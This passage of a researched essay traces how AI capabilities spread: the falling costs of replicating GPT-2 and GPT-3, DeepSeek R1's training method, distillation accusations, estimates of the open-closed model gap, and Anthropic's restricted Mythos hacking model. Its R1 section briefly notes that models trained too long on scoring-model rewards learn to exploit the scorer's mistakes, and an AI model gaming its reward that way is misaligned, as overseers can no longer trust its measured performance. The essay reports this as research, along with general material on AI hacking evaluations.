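In 2025 Karpathy released Nanochat, which trains a small chatbot from start to finish. The first version needed about 12 hours on eight Nvidia H100 chips, or about $290 at $24 an hour, to do slightly better than the largest GPT-2. Willison (2026) reported that by the end of January 2026 Karpathy had reduced this to 3.04 hours and about $73, compared with Karpathy's estimate of $43,000 for the original in 2019. Karpathy compared the models using CORE, a combined score from 22 tests. The software company Apidog gives a later record of 1.65 hours and $48, though its post is undated and also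 promotes the company's products.

The price fell from $43,000 to $73 in seven years, a factor of about 600, or a halving every nine months. The general cost model, in which hardware performance per dollar doubles every 24 months and algorithmic efficiency every 8.4 months, predicts a much faster fall, to about $4. Hardware alone would have brought the price to roughly $3,900, so better methods account for the remaining factor of 53, or a doubling in efficiency about every 15 months.

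The difference fits the earlier warning that some improvements work only at large scale, since GPT-2 is tiny by current standards. Effort probably matters too. Few people had a reason to make a 2019 model cheaper until Karpathy and his contributors started competing on price, and they then cut it by three-quarters within months. The estimate is also rough, because rental prices vary and nobody outside OpenAI knows what the company paid.

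### How GPT-3 spread

OpenAI published a paper describing GPT-3 in May 2020 and then sold access to the model through an application programming interface (API), which let customers' software send text to the model and receive its reply. In Tech Brew's *On OpenAI's 5th birthday, we chatted with co-founder Greg Brockman* (2020), Brockman described GPT-3 and the API as OpenAI's first general-purpose system with immediate commercial use. The company had added a for-profit arm in 2019, so it now had a business reason as well as a safety reason to keep the model's parameters private.

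In the most detailed account of what happened next, a 2022 study for Rethink Priorities, Ben Cottier estimated that the final training run for GPT-3 cost $12 million in compute, with a plausible range of $5 million to $33 million. Two years later, Meta's final run for its copy, OPT-175B, cost about $1.7 million. Including experiments and failed attempts, Meta spent about $6 million, an eighth of the $49 million total for GPT-3. OpenAI's core team had 25 people and Meta's had 11.

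Much of the saving came from hardware, because Meta's Nvidia A100 chips could be up to six times as efficient as the V100s used to train GPT-3. Free software and published advice also helped. The cost fell from $12 million to $1.7 million, halving about every eight and a half months, which is close to the rate for GPT-2. This figure is rough because OpenAI's cost is uncertain.

Money and skill can partly replace each other. Cottier thought that a group with about $10 million for compute could have replicated GPT-3 with about four people who had two years' combined full-time experience training large models, because it could afford mistakes. With only $2 million, it would have needed the staff and chips of the top three to seven laboratories. Leahy's failed run shows why skill matters more on a small budget. He had enough chips but lost the whole run because of his settings, and at GPT-3's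 scale that kind of error costs millions.

Data was a smaller obstacle. Cottier estimated that gathering the raw text cost about $660,000, roughly a thirtieth of the total compute cost in a typical project. Salaries came to $1.7 million, about a sixteenth, though his estimate of that ratio ranges from an eightieth to a third.

Published details helped imitators less than might be expected. Every developer Cottier studied had described its model's design and training settings, and he estimated that this saved a replicator about 8 percent of its compute. The volunteer collective EleutherAI saved about a month by using GPT-3's settings for its own model, GPT-NeoX-20B, but the lack of public training code delayed it by about two months, and the lack of a ready dataset by another four weeks. Meta, which had more staff, lost only about two weeks to the lack of code. All these estimates have wide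 ranges, but the delays are small compared with the gap in size between EleutherAI's model, at 20 billion parameters, and GPT-3, at 175 billion.

Sponsorship could close such a gap only when the model was cheap to train. Google's gift of $50,000 in computing was enough for two students to rebuild GPT-2, but a gift to rebuild GPT-3 would have had to be more than 200 times larger, not counting failed attempts.

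### The first downloadable models of similar quality

At least nine models like GPT-3 appeared before OPT-175B, and none of their developers made the parameters widely available. From 2022, people outside those companies had more models to choose from.

| Model | Developer | Date | Who could obtain the parameters | Quality compared with GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | DeepMind | December 2020 | DeepMind only | Better |
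| OPT-175B | Meta | May 2022 | Approved researchers | About 2% less accurate |
| BLOOM | BigScience | July 2022 | Anyone | Similar design, not clearly better |
| GLM-130B | Tsinghua University and Zhipu AI | August 2022 | People who applied | Probably better |

The figure for OPT-175B is an average over the 14 benchmarks for which Cottier could find results for both models. It just meets his 2 percent limit for a successful replication. He admitted that the limit was somewhat arbitrary and that he chose it partly because Meta had described its model as comparable to GPT-3, so using it to call the two equal is slightly circular. An average can also hide large differences on single tests, so May 2022 is best read as the earliest reasonable date for a replication.

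The strictest test, which requires a model both clearly better than GPT-3 and free for anyone to download immediately, gives a later date. In mid-November 2022, thirty months after the GPT-3 paper, Cottier was still 90 percent confident that no such model existed.

Having the parameters could save a lot of money. Producing 150 million words cost about $4,000 through OpenAI's service, compared with $240 for someone running BLOOM on rented machines. Cottier also estimated the cost of something closer to the disinformation campaigns that OpenAI had feared in 2019. Writing as much text as 1 percent of all tweets for a year would cost about $160,000 in compute and $250,000 in salaries. Many governments and companies could afford that, so cost offered little protection once the parameters were available. The skill required still offered some protection for a while, since he thought only hundreds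 to thousands of people had the resources and ability to run such a model themselves.

### What withholding achieved

Withholding GPT-2 delayed others by about six months, until the Brown students released their copy. It mostly delayed people who could not train a model themselves, such as hobbyists, ordinary spammers and academics without much computing power. It did little to slow well-equipped groups, since more than five had their own version by August.

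The delay lasted as long as it did because other developers cooperated. Hugging Face, which makes language software, decided against releasing a large GPT-2. The Grover team published only its smaller models at first, and the startup AI21 Labs did the same with its text generator. Leahy kept his model private too. This cooperation is probably OpenAI's clearest success, since the company had set out to change what researchers considered acceptable to publish. But voluntary restraint works only while every capable group agrees, and Gokaslan and Cohen disagreed, arguing that so many people could replicate GPT-2 that withholding it protected nobody.

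Cohen also told MIT Technology Review (*OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI*, 2019) that withholding slowed work on defences more than it slowed copying, because the best tools for spotting fake text were models like GPT-2. He was partly right. From May 2019 OpenAI published about 250,000 text samples from each version of the model, including the unreleased ones, so researchers could train detectors without the parameters. But they could not use those samples to study versions retrained for a particular purpose, which were harder to detect.

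OpenAI worked with four universities and institutes during the nine months to study persuasion, extremist use, bias and detection. The research improved knowledge of the risks but produced no reliable defence. OpenAI chose these partners itself. The Stanford report recommended that a neutral board choose them in future, so that auditors would not fear losing access if they published unflattering results.

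GPT-3's parameters stayed unavailable for much longer, but the effect again depended on who wanted them. DeepMind and Google could train their own models once OpenAI's paper had shown how well scaling worked. Cottier thinks OpenAI delayed the paper by about four months and DeepMind delayed its Gopher paper by nine, partly to postpone wide access, and that both delays probably slowed others down. Universities, small companies and independent programmers waited two years or more for Meta and BigScience to pay for replacements. In the meantime they could use GPT-3 through OpenAI's service, on OpenAI's terms.

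Keeping parameters private also requires good security. In 2022, Stability AI planned to let people use its image generator Stable Diffusion online before releasing the parameters, but someone leaked them after 12 days, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

OpenAI has since changed its view of the GPT-2 decision. In a 2025 safety post, it described its approach as "outsized caution" relative to the model's apparent power, and linked it to a belief that highly capable AI would arrive in a sudden jump. Miles Brundage, who worked on the release and later led OpenAI's policy research, rejected this account. He said that the staged release had nothing to do with expecting a jump, and that many security experts had thanked the company at the time (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*). He also objected to a standard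 under which developers keep releasing models unless someone has overwhelming evidence of imminent danger.

Brundage has the better argument about 2019, because OpenAI did not know how people would use the model and had said openly that it was unsure of its decision. The critics were right that GPT-2 itself did little visible harm. Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director at the time, later warned against using imagined future risks to justify present policy, a lesson Willison summarised in 2024. Clark still wanted governments to monitor how AI systems spread.

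Competition eventually changed OpenAI's policy more than the safety debate did. After the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong open-weight model in January 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had been "on the wrong side of history" about open models. That spring, OpenAI announced plans for its first open-weight language model since GPT-2 (Tech Brew, 2025).

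## Reasoning models and the gap between open and closed models

Shortly before Altman's remark, on 20 January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model of the type OpenAI had introduced four months earlier with o1. OpenAI kept o1's parameters and training method private and hid the text in which o1 worked out its answers. DeepSeek published R1's parameters and training method and let users read its reasoning.

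Small groups soon made cheap, partial copies of reasoning models, often by training on the outputs of a stronger one. US companies have accused Chinese laboratories of doing the same on a much larger scale. This copying may help explain why the best open-weight models are now only months behind the best closed ones, with estimates ranging from about two months to ten.

### What OpenAI showed and what it hid

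A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before it answers. It may try one approach, find a mistake and start again.

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) announced o1 on 12 September with exam results that people outside the field could understand. With one attempt per problem, o1 solved 74 percent of the 2024 AIME, a hard mathematics exam for American high-school students, while OpenAI's earlier GPT-4o solved about a tenth. With 1,000 attempts per problem and a program to choose among them, o1 reached 93 percent, a score that would place it among the country's top 500 students. It also beat specialists with PhDs on GPQA Diamond, a test in biology, chemistry and physics, although OpenAI cautioned that this did not make it more capable than a PhD in every respect.

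Rivals and investors could learn more from two graphs in the same announcement, which showed o1's accuracy rising smoothly with the compute used in training and with the compute used on each answer. OpenAI had found another way to improve performance by spending more money, and it said the limits on this approach were quite different from the limits on training with ever more text.

OpenAI showed users only a summary of o1's chain of thought. It wanted to monitor the raw text for signs of manipulation, which meant leaving it unpolished and therefore unsuitable for users. OpenAI also cited user experience and competitive advantage; a rival could have used the raw text as training material. API customers still paid for the hidden text, as Willison noted in *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*.

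### How DeepSeek trained R1

*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes the method in detail. DeepSeek started with V3, a language model already trained to predict text on 14.8 trillion tokens. It then trained the model further with reinforcement learning, or trial and error, on questions whose answers a computer can check.

For each question, the model wrote 16 answers, each with its reasoning. A simple program compared the final result with the known solution, or ran the model's code against a set of tests. A correct answer earned 1 and a wrong one 0, with a further reward for following the required format. Training then made the better answers more likely and the worse ones less likely, according to each answer's advantage:

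A = (r − mean) / standard deviation

Here r is the answer's reward, and the mean and standard deviation are taken over all 16 answers to that question. If four of the 16 are correct, each correct answer has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If 12 are correct, the values are +0.58 and −1.73. A correct answer to a hard question therefore counts for more than a correct answer to an easy one. If all 16 answers are right or all wrong, the model learns nothing from the question.

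DeepSeek first trained a version called R1-Zero without human examples of reasoning. It wrote about 5.3 million answers over 10,400 training steps of 32 questions each. Its accuracy on the AIME rose from 15.6 percent to 77.9 percent, and its answers grew longer as it checked and revised its work more often.

R1-Zero's output was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. To make R1, DeepSeek went back to V3 and first trained it on a few thousand readable examples. The resulting model solved 59.0 percent of the AIME problems, well below R1-Zero's score. A round of reinforcement learning, about 800,000 further examples and a final round of reinforcement learning raised the score to 79.8 percent.

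The method works best when a computer can check the answers. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because they are difficult to check. For tasks such as writing, it used other models to score the answers, but only for the last 400 training steps, because a model trained on such scores for too long learns to exploit the scoring model's mistakes.

### What the demonstration gave away

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
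|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.3% | 60.3% | 50.6% |
| o1-preview | 44.6% | 85.5% | 73.3% |
| o1 | 74.4% | 94.8% | 77.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| s1-32B | 56.7% | 93.0% | 59.6% |

These are the developers' own results for single attempts, so small differences mean little. R1 did slightly better than o1 in mathematics and worse in science. It appeared 130 days after OpenAI announced o1, but only about six weeks after the full version's general release in December 2024.

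The lag is longer on a broader measure. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) combines several benchmarks from the period into one score, on which R1 was 12.1 points below o1. DeepSeek's May 2025 update closed that gap, eight and a half months after the release of o1-preview.

OpenAI had not revealed its algorithm, but DeepSeek already had its own version of reinforcement learning, published earlier in 2024. According to Cloutier and colleagues, every major laboratory was publishing work on longer reasoning by the middle of that year. o1 added evidence that the approach worked at scale. OpenAI attributed the model's gains to reinforcement learning and showed that more of it kept helping, which was probably enough to make rivals move people and chips to the problem. Interconnects' *Kimi K3 the open weights escalation* credits DeepSeek with pivoting faster than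 many American companies. Alibaba was faster still, releasing a smaller open-weight reasoning model, QwQ-32B-preview, in November 2024, though it did not disclose its training method.

### Cheap copies and the models underneath

The last project in the table was much cheaper. *s1* (2025) trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Alibaba, on only 1,000 questions with reasoning from Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. The training took 26 minutes on 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which would cost about $21 at the $3 an hour per chip that Karpathy paid for Nanochat. The resulting model beat o1-preview in mathematics but was well behind it in science.

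OpenAI hid o1's reasoning, but this project was still possible because Google let API users see the reasoning of a comparable model. Other groups trained similar models, Sky-T1 and Bespoke-32B, on the outputs of QwQ and R1.

These copies also shortened the wait for home users. R1 has 671 billion parameters, far too many for a home computer. A model with 32 billion parameters, compressed to four bits per parameter, takes up about 16 gigabytes and fits on a gaming card such as the RTX 5090. Within five months of OpenAI's announcement, someone with such a card could run a model roughly as good as o1-preview at competition mathematics, though without its knowledge of science.

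The $21 does not include the far larger cost of training Alibaba's base model. DeepSeek likewise put the compute for R1's reasoning training at $294,000, compared with about $5.6 million for its base model, V3. Neither figure includes earlier research or failed experiments.

Projects that start from a weak model achieve much less. TinyZero, a January 2025 project at the University of California, Berkeley, applied R1-Zero's method to very small models for less than $30. A version with 3 billion parameters learned to search for solutions to a number puzzle, while one with half a billion only guessed. Neither comes close to o1, because they practised only the puzzle.

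The advantage formula explains part of the difference. If a model has a probability p of solving a problem, the chance that at least one of 16 attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^16.

That chance is 93 percent for a model with a 15.6 percent success rate, V3's starting average on the AIME. It is under 2 percent for a model with a 0.1 percent success rate, so a weak model would spend nearly all its training on questions it can't learn from. Real problems vary in difficulty, and a developer can begin with easier ones, but the model still has to succeed sometimes before it can improve.

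### Distillation, from Alpaca to the accusations

Distillation gets around this problem by supplying good answers from outside. A group without access to the stronger model's parameters can do it in four steps:

1. Collect questions, either from people or from a model that invents them.
2. Send the questions to the stronger model, the "teacher", and save its answers, including the reasoning if it is visible.
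3. Discard bad answers, for example by checking them against known solutions.
4. Train a weaker model, the "student", to predict the saved answers word by word, just as it learned to predict web pages.

A company distilling its own model can do better, because it can also use the probabilities the teacher gave to every possible next word. A customer of a closed model usually sees only the chosen words, but can ask the teacher to grade the student's answers and use the grades as rewards in reinforcement learning.

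The best-known early example is Alpaca, from Stanford University in March 2023. Starting from 175 tasks written by people, the researchers used an OpenAI model to produce 52,000 instructions with answers, for less than $500. They then spent less than $100 training the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA on them. In a blind comparison by the team's own members, Alpaca won 90 times and the OpenAI model won 89 times.

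That near-tie was misleading. Later in 2023, researchers at Berkeley found that such imitations picked up the teacher model's fluent, confident style much more readily than its knowledge, and closed little of the gap on harder tests. Copying a reasoning model seems to transfer more, at least in mathematics, where s1's scores do not depend on how convincing an answer sounds. The student model may already have the mathematical knowledge and need only training in working through problems carefully.

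In January 2025, days after R1's release, OpenAI told the Financial Times that it had seen evidence of DeepSeek distilling its models. OpenAI's terms forbid customers from using its outputs to build competing models. In February 2026, Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It attributed about 13 million of them to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. OpenAI and Anthropic compete with the companies they accused, and outsiders cannot inspect the account records behind the accusations.

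DeepSeek responded in an appendix to the R1 paper, where Guo and colleagues state that V3's initial training used ordinary web pages and e-books, with no deliberate use of OpenAI's outputs. They acknowledge that some of those pages contained many answers from OpenAI's models, so V3 may have learned from them indirectly. They also say R1's reasoning examples came from DeepSeek's own models. The reply is specific, but outsiders cannot check it because DeepSeek did not publish the training data. It also concerns only V3 and R1, so it does not answer Anthropic's charge about Claude or cover Moonshot or MiniMax.

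### How much distillation shortens the lag

The clearest measurements come from companies that distilled their own models. *Scale or Reason?* (2025) compares small models that learned from a stronger teacher with small models trained by reinforcement learning alone. DeepSeek's distilled model averaged 71.55 across several benchmarks, against 58.45 for the one trained without a teacher. The gap was much smaller for the French company Mistral, at 60.71 against 58.91. Distillation helps small models, but neither comparison measures how much a large laboratory gains by distilling a rival's model that it can access only through an API.

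A rough calculation suggests that the disputed exchanges could not have replaced ordinary training. DeepSeek's own 800,000 examples averaged 5,355 tokens. At that length, the 16 million exchanges with Claude would have contained about 86 billion tokens, or 0.6 percent of the text used to train V3. The accused companies still needed a strong base model. But s1 needed only 1,000 examples to change its base model's behaviour, so a small amount of high-quality text can matter a great deal.

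The speed of Chinese progress is weaker evidence of distillation. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) found that from about August to October 2025 Chinese models improved faster than American ones on a popular index, despite having less compute. Distillation could explain this, but so could the relative ease of following rather than leading, companies tuning their models to the index, or the comparison covering only the fastest-growing Chinese laboratories. scaling01 does not think the timing is a good estimate of when large-scale distillation began.

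Nathan Lambert, who writes the Interconnects newsletter, thinks the attention to distillation is misplaced. In *Reading today's open-closed performance gap* (2026), he argues that much recent progress depends on reinforcement-learning environments, which are practice tasks with automatic scoring. Leading US laboratories pay enormous sums for new ones, and followers, many of them Chinese, buy them later for much less. His argument would fit the R1 experiments, in which a model trained on questions with checkable answers improved fivefold on the AIME without a teacher model. Distillation probably shortens the lag, but this evidence doesn't show by how many months.

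### Measuring the gap

The gap is usually measured as the time between an open model and the first closed model that reached the same score on some test. Raschka (2026) gives a recent example in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*. Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose parameters Moonshot released on 4 November 2026, scored 337 on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 64 days earlier.

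By 3 December the same model was 93 days behind, because the gap grows by a day every day until a better open model arrives. If each new open model arrived 64 days behind and releases were 90 days apart, the average gap would be 64 + 45 = 109 days. Studies that measure on release days therefore report smaller gaps than studies that average over every day.

Epoch AI measures the gap between open and closed models as a daily average. For each day, it takes the best open model on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and finds the latest date on which the leading closed model was not clearly better. In October 2025, it put the average gap since January 2023 at three months. Its average for January to May 2026 is four months, but the two periods differ so much in length that this is only weak evidence of a widening gap.

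Epoch AI's test is also lenient. To allow for uncertainty, it recalculates the scores many times from random samples of the benchmark results, and counts an open model as having caught up with a closed one if it wins in at least 5 percent of the recalculations. If the open model's actual score must be higher, the gap grows from four months to six.

The 2026 analysis of 17 benchmarks measured the time between a closed model first passing a given score on each test and an open model doing so, usually in steps of 5 percentage points. This lag was almost twice as long on private tests as on public ones.

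Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models, also publishes an Intelligence Index. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) uses it to measure how far behind closed models each open model was when it beat all earlier open models. DeepSeek V3 was 9.8 months behind when it matched Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus in December 2024. By June 2026, the gap on release had fallen to between 2 and 3.5 months.

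Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) measured the length of task, in human working time, that models can complete with a 50% success rate. At any given time, closed models could handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as open models could. The task length for closed models doubled every 5.5 months, so open models were about 4.4 months behind (5.5 × log2(1.74)).

| Source | Period | Basis | Gap in months |
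|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | January 2023 to October 2025 | ECI, daily average | 3 |
| Epoch AI | January to May 2026 | ECI, daily average | 4, or 6 with the stricter test |
| Analysis of 17 benchmarks | 2026 | Public tests | 4 to 6 |
| Analysis of 17 benchmarks | 2026 | Private tests | 8 to 10 |
| yaroslavvb | December 2024 | Intelligence Index, on release | 9.8 |
| yaroslavvb | To June 2026 | Intelligence Index, on release | 2 to 3.5 |
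| Mozilla | September 2026 | Length of task | 4.4 |
| Raschka | 3 December 2026 | Progress Index, on that day | 3.1 |

### Why the figures differ

Much of the variation in these estimates comes from the choice of tests. For example, in July 2026, the day after Moonshot announced Kimi K3, scaling01 estimated that it was about a month and a half behind on the Intelligence Index and just over five months behind on the ECI. Raschka estimated 95 days using the Progress Index, though he counted from the day the parameters became available.

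Artificial Analysis chooses the weight of each test in its Intelligence Index, and according to scaling01 agent tasks and short coding problems make up 58 percent of it. The ECI estimates how hard each test is from the results. In a simple version of such a model,

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))),

where θ is the model's ability, b is the ability needed to score 50 percent, and a is how sharply the test separates strong models from weak ones. If b is 150 and a is 0.1, a model with an ability of 150 scores 50 percent and one with 160 scores 73 percent. Hard tests therefore help to set a model's place on the scale even if few models do well on them. Kimi K3 was weak on one of these, the advanced mathematics test FrontierMath, where it trailed a seven-month-old OpenAI model.

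The tests also change over time. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 60 on the Intelligence Index in April 2026, according to Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026). Willison reported that the newer Claude Fable 5.1 scored 53 that autumn, presumably because Artificial Analysis had made the index harder. Raschka used the Progress Index because it keeps models from different years on one scale. yaroslavvb applied a single recent version of the Intelligence Index to every model, but its tests are so hard that older models' scores bunch near the bottom. The 9.8-month gap for DeepSeek V3 is therefore less certain than the later figures. Cloutier and colleagues, who chose tests from the period, found that V3 had nearly matched GPT-4o, which was about seven months old.

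Tuning to public benchmarks makes open models look closer to closed ones than they are. Lambert thinks Chinese laboratories focus slightly more on benchmarks than their US rivals, partly because they want to appear close behind. He considers their models strong but less reliable in long sessions. Cloutier and colleagues gave Kimi K3 a higher combined score than Claude Fable 5, but preferred Fable 5 for their daily work.

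Tuning probably explains much of the difference between public and private tests, but private tests can also be biased. To keep their questions secret, testers often run Chinese models on other companies' servers, where a faulty installation can lower a model's score. The private estimate of an eight-to-ten-month gap may therefore be somewhat too high. The gap can also vary by ability. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a longer gap in hacking than Epoch AI's general estimate.

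The trend is uncertain for similar reasons. The analysis of 17 benchmarks found that the gap was smallest around R1's release and has grown since, while the Intelligence Index shows it shrinking. Cloutier and colleagues see it reopening whenever a closed laboratory finds a new approach, then closing about twice as fast each time. That pattern is based on three periods and depends on which models they chose. For the latest period, the catch-up time was 4.8 months measured against Claude Opus 4.5 and six months against GPT-5.2.

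All these measures estimate how long ago closed models reached the level of the best open model. Estimating how long others will take to match a new closed model requires a forecast. In July 2026 scaling01 predicted that Chinese models would reach the general ability of Claude Mythos Preview in March 2027, eleven months after Anthropic announced it. scaling01 rated Claude Fable 5 almost as highly as Mythos Preview, and Kimi K3.1 Pro had passed Fable 5 on Raschka's index by November. This suggests that the wait could be shorter, though it does not refute the forecast because the two indexes differ.

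Public comparisons also leave out models that closed laboratories have not yet released. Anthropic's employees had access to Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the announcement. GPT-4 finished training 218 days before its release, according to Cloutier and colleagues. Adding such a delay to a public gap of three or four months could double it, but open developers also test their models before release, so only the difference between the delays should be added. Outsiders also cannot distil an unreleased model through an API, because they cannot send it questions.

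## Claude Mythos Preview and restricted access to hacking ability

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it did not plan to make generally available. The model was unusually good at finding flaws in software and at writing exploits, which are programs that use a flaw to crash a system or take control of it. Anthropic gave it to selected defenders so that they could repair their software before attackers had a comparable tool. The plan depended on defenders fixing flaws before other developers matched the model.

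### Who got the model, and on what terms

Anthropic called the access program Project Glasswing. Its eleven outside launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that supports open-source software. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access and could use the model on their own code and open-source code.

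Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits, an average of roughly $2 million per organisation. After the preview period, participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. At those prices, $100 million would cover 4 trillion tokens of input or 800 billion of output. Anthropic also donated $4 million to open-source groups, $2.5 million of it through the Linux Foundation and $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation. These donations to the people who would have to repair the flaws, many of them volunteers, were much smaller than the credits for finding them.

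Anthropic expanded Project Glasswing in June, as Davison reported in *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach* (2026). The same month it released Claude Mythos 5, a separate and modestly stronger model. On 6 October, six months after restricting the first Mythos model to organisations it picked, Anthropic launched a larger version of its Cyber Verification Program, in which security professionals apply to use its models with fewer of the filters that block hacking requests. All three tiers of the program include Anthropic's most capable models, among them Mythos 5.1, so any qualifying security team could now apply to use a newer Mythos model. Glasswing members moved to the tier called Specialized Access.

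### What the announcement signalled

Most people could not try the model, so Anthropic described software flaws the model had found, including a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, and a 16-year-old one in FFmpeg, a widely used video program. Automated tests had run the faulty line in FFmpeg five million times without catching the problem. The developers had already fixed both flaws.

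For many flaws that had not yet been fixed, Anthropic published a cryptographic hash of the details. A hash is a short code computed from a document, and changing even one letter produces a different code. When Anthropic publishes the details, anyone can compute their hash and confirm that the same text existed in April, though a match does not prove that the flaw was serious.

Anthropic also addressed governments, arguing that AI would make cyberattacks more frequent and destructive, and that the United States and its allies therefore had to keep a decisive lead in AI. It had already been discussing the model with US officials. It warned software companies that others would soon have similar abilities, and invited rival AI developers to help set standards. Anthropic attributed the model's hacking skill to general strength in coding and reasoning, so potential customers could infer that its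 next models would be very good at programming.

Some security experts thought the main purpose was publicity. Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, called the program a "fantastic PR move" and said it was untrue that Mythos found flaws better than other models. He also objected that Anthropic withheld details and expected people to trust it. OpenAI faced a similar charge over GPT-2 in 2019, but the evidence here is easier to check because a software developer can usually tell whether a reported flaw exists.

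### How large the lead was

The best independent analysis is Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), which treats finding flaws and writing exploits as separate skills. For exploits, Epoch AI combined about fifteen hacking tests into one index, drew a straight line through the scores of leading models since early 2025, and calculated when that line would reach Mythos Preview's score. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released the same month as Mythos Preview, was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months).

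The lead had looked smaller at first. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. Mythos Preview completed the attack in 3 of 10 runs and GPT-5.5 in 2 of 10. No earlier model had completed it. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) concluded that the head start promised to defenders was disappearing faster than expected.

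That conclusion was premature because a difference of one run in ten is too small to rank the models, and AISI had tested an early version of Mythos Preview. AISI later received a newer version, which became the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated networks. Many older tests were also too easy to separate the two models. When the US government ran both models on ExploitBench, a newer and harder test, Mythos Preview scored 57.2 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 40.7 percent.

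It is less clear how much better Mythos Preview was at finding flaws. Epoch AI counted the serious software flaws that 21 notable organisations recorded in CVE, the standard public catalogue. The count was 2.42 times its 2025 baseline in April and 3.62 times in May. But the number of flaws found depends on the quality of the model and the money spent on searching. Glasswing's credits paid for a lot of extra searching, and OpenAI had a similar program called Daybreak. If an older model would have found as many flaws per dollar, spending 3.6 times as much could have produced the whole increase.

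Individual users reported mixed results. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, considered Mythos Preview as good as elite security researchers, though the model found no new kinds of flaw. The security company Palo Alto Networks said that frontier models, including OpenAI's, did a year's worth of its usual testing in under three weeks. But Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw in curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than earlier tools. Those tools had already searched curl's code, however, so there may have been little left to find.

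Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview was a large advance in writing exploits, but that its advantage in finding flaws came mostly from raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws mattered. This conclusion fits the evidence better than Anthropic's claim of a leap in both skills or Schneier's flat denial.

### Small open models and the showcased flaws

The security startup AISLE claimed that some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. If so, part of the ability Anthropic was restricting was already available to anyone.

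The main reply is that the result depends on how much help the small models had. Epoch AI, which reported the claim, did not describe the test. Recognising a flaw in a passage of code someone has already singled out is much easier than finding it in a whole program, where a model must also avoid flagging thousands of sound passages.

False alarms add up when flaws are rare, as they did for OpenAI's detector of GPT-2 text. Suppose a program has 10,000 functions (short blocks of code), ten of them flawed, and a small model flags nine of the ten but also 10 percent of the sound ones. The user gets 999 false alarms, and checking them at an hour each would take about six months of full-time work.

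A model that can write exploits can do some of this checking itself, since a working exploit proves the flaw is real. Epoch AI thought this was partly why Mythos Preview raised so few false alarms. So even if AISLE's claim is true, it may not show that a small model could do the same job. It does suggest that defenders or attackers with a cheap model and a good way to check its answers could find some of the same flaws.

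### How AISI measured the gap

In July 2026 AISI published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, its first estimate of how far the best open-weight models were behind closed ones at hacking. The estimate uses two kinds of test.

The first is a set of 70 narrow tasks, each of which tests a particular skill, such as analysing a program without its source code or breaking weak encryption. AISI grades them by the experience a person would typically need:

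- 18 tasks for someone with a technical background but little security experience;
- 25 for someone with one to three years' experience in security;
- 19 for someone with three to ten years;
- 8 for someone with more than ten years.

Each model got five attempts at every task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, succeeded about as often as the best closed models from four months earlier, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex. DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

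The second kind of test uses simulated networks, which AISI calls cyber ranges. A model starts with access to one part of the network and must work through a chain of steps to reach a goal. The 32-step attack runs on one of these networks, which has about 20 computers, and AISI estimates it would take a human expert around 20 hours. Models usually got ten runs of up to 100 million tokens each. On average, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was released almost seven months earlier. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled.

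AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has few such networks. It also cannot tell whether a stalled model lacks the hacking skill for the next step or failed to keep track of a long task. The networks had no human defenders and no penalty for setting off an alarm, so completing one does not show that a model could break into a well-defended company.

Together, the two tests put open models four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. The gap has probably narrowed, but by an uncertain amount, because the estimates overlap and the newer one covers only two open models.

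Open models were also cheaper. A 100-million-token run on a simulated network cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. Comparing these prices directly is misleading because V4-Pro did not get as far, so AISI also compared costs on narrow tasks that both models in a pair solved every time. On those tasks, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 a task and V4-Pro $0.28, about 45 times less. Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 and GLM-5.2 $6.12. An attacker who can wait a few months may therefore pay much less for the same ability.

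### Catching up with Mythos

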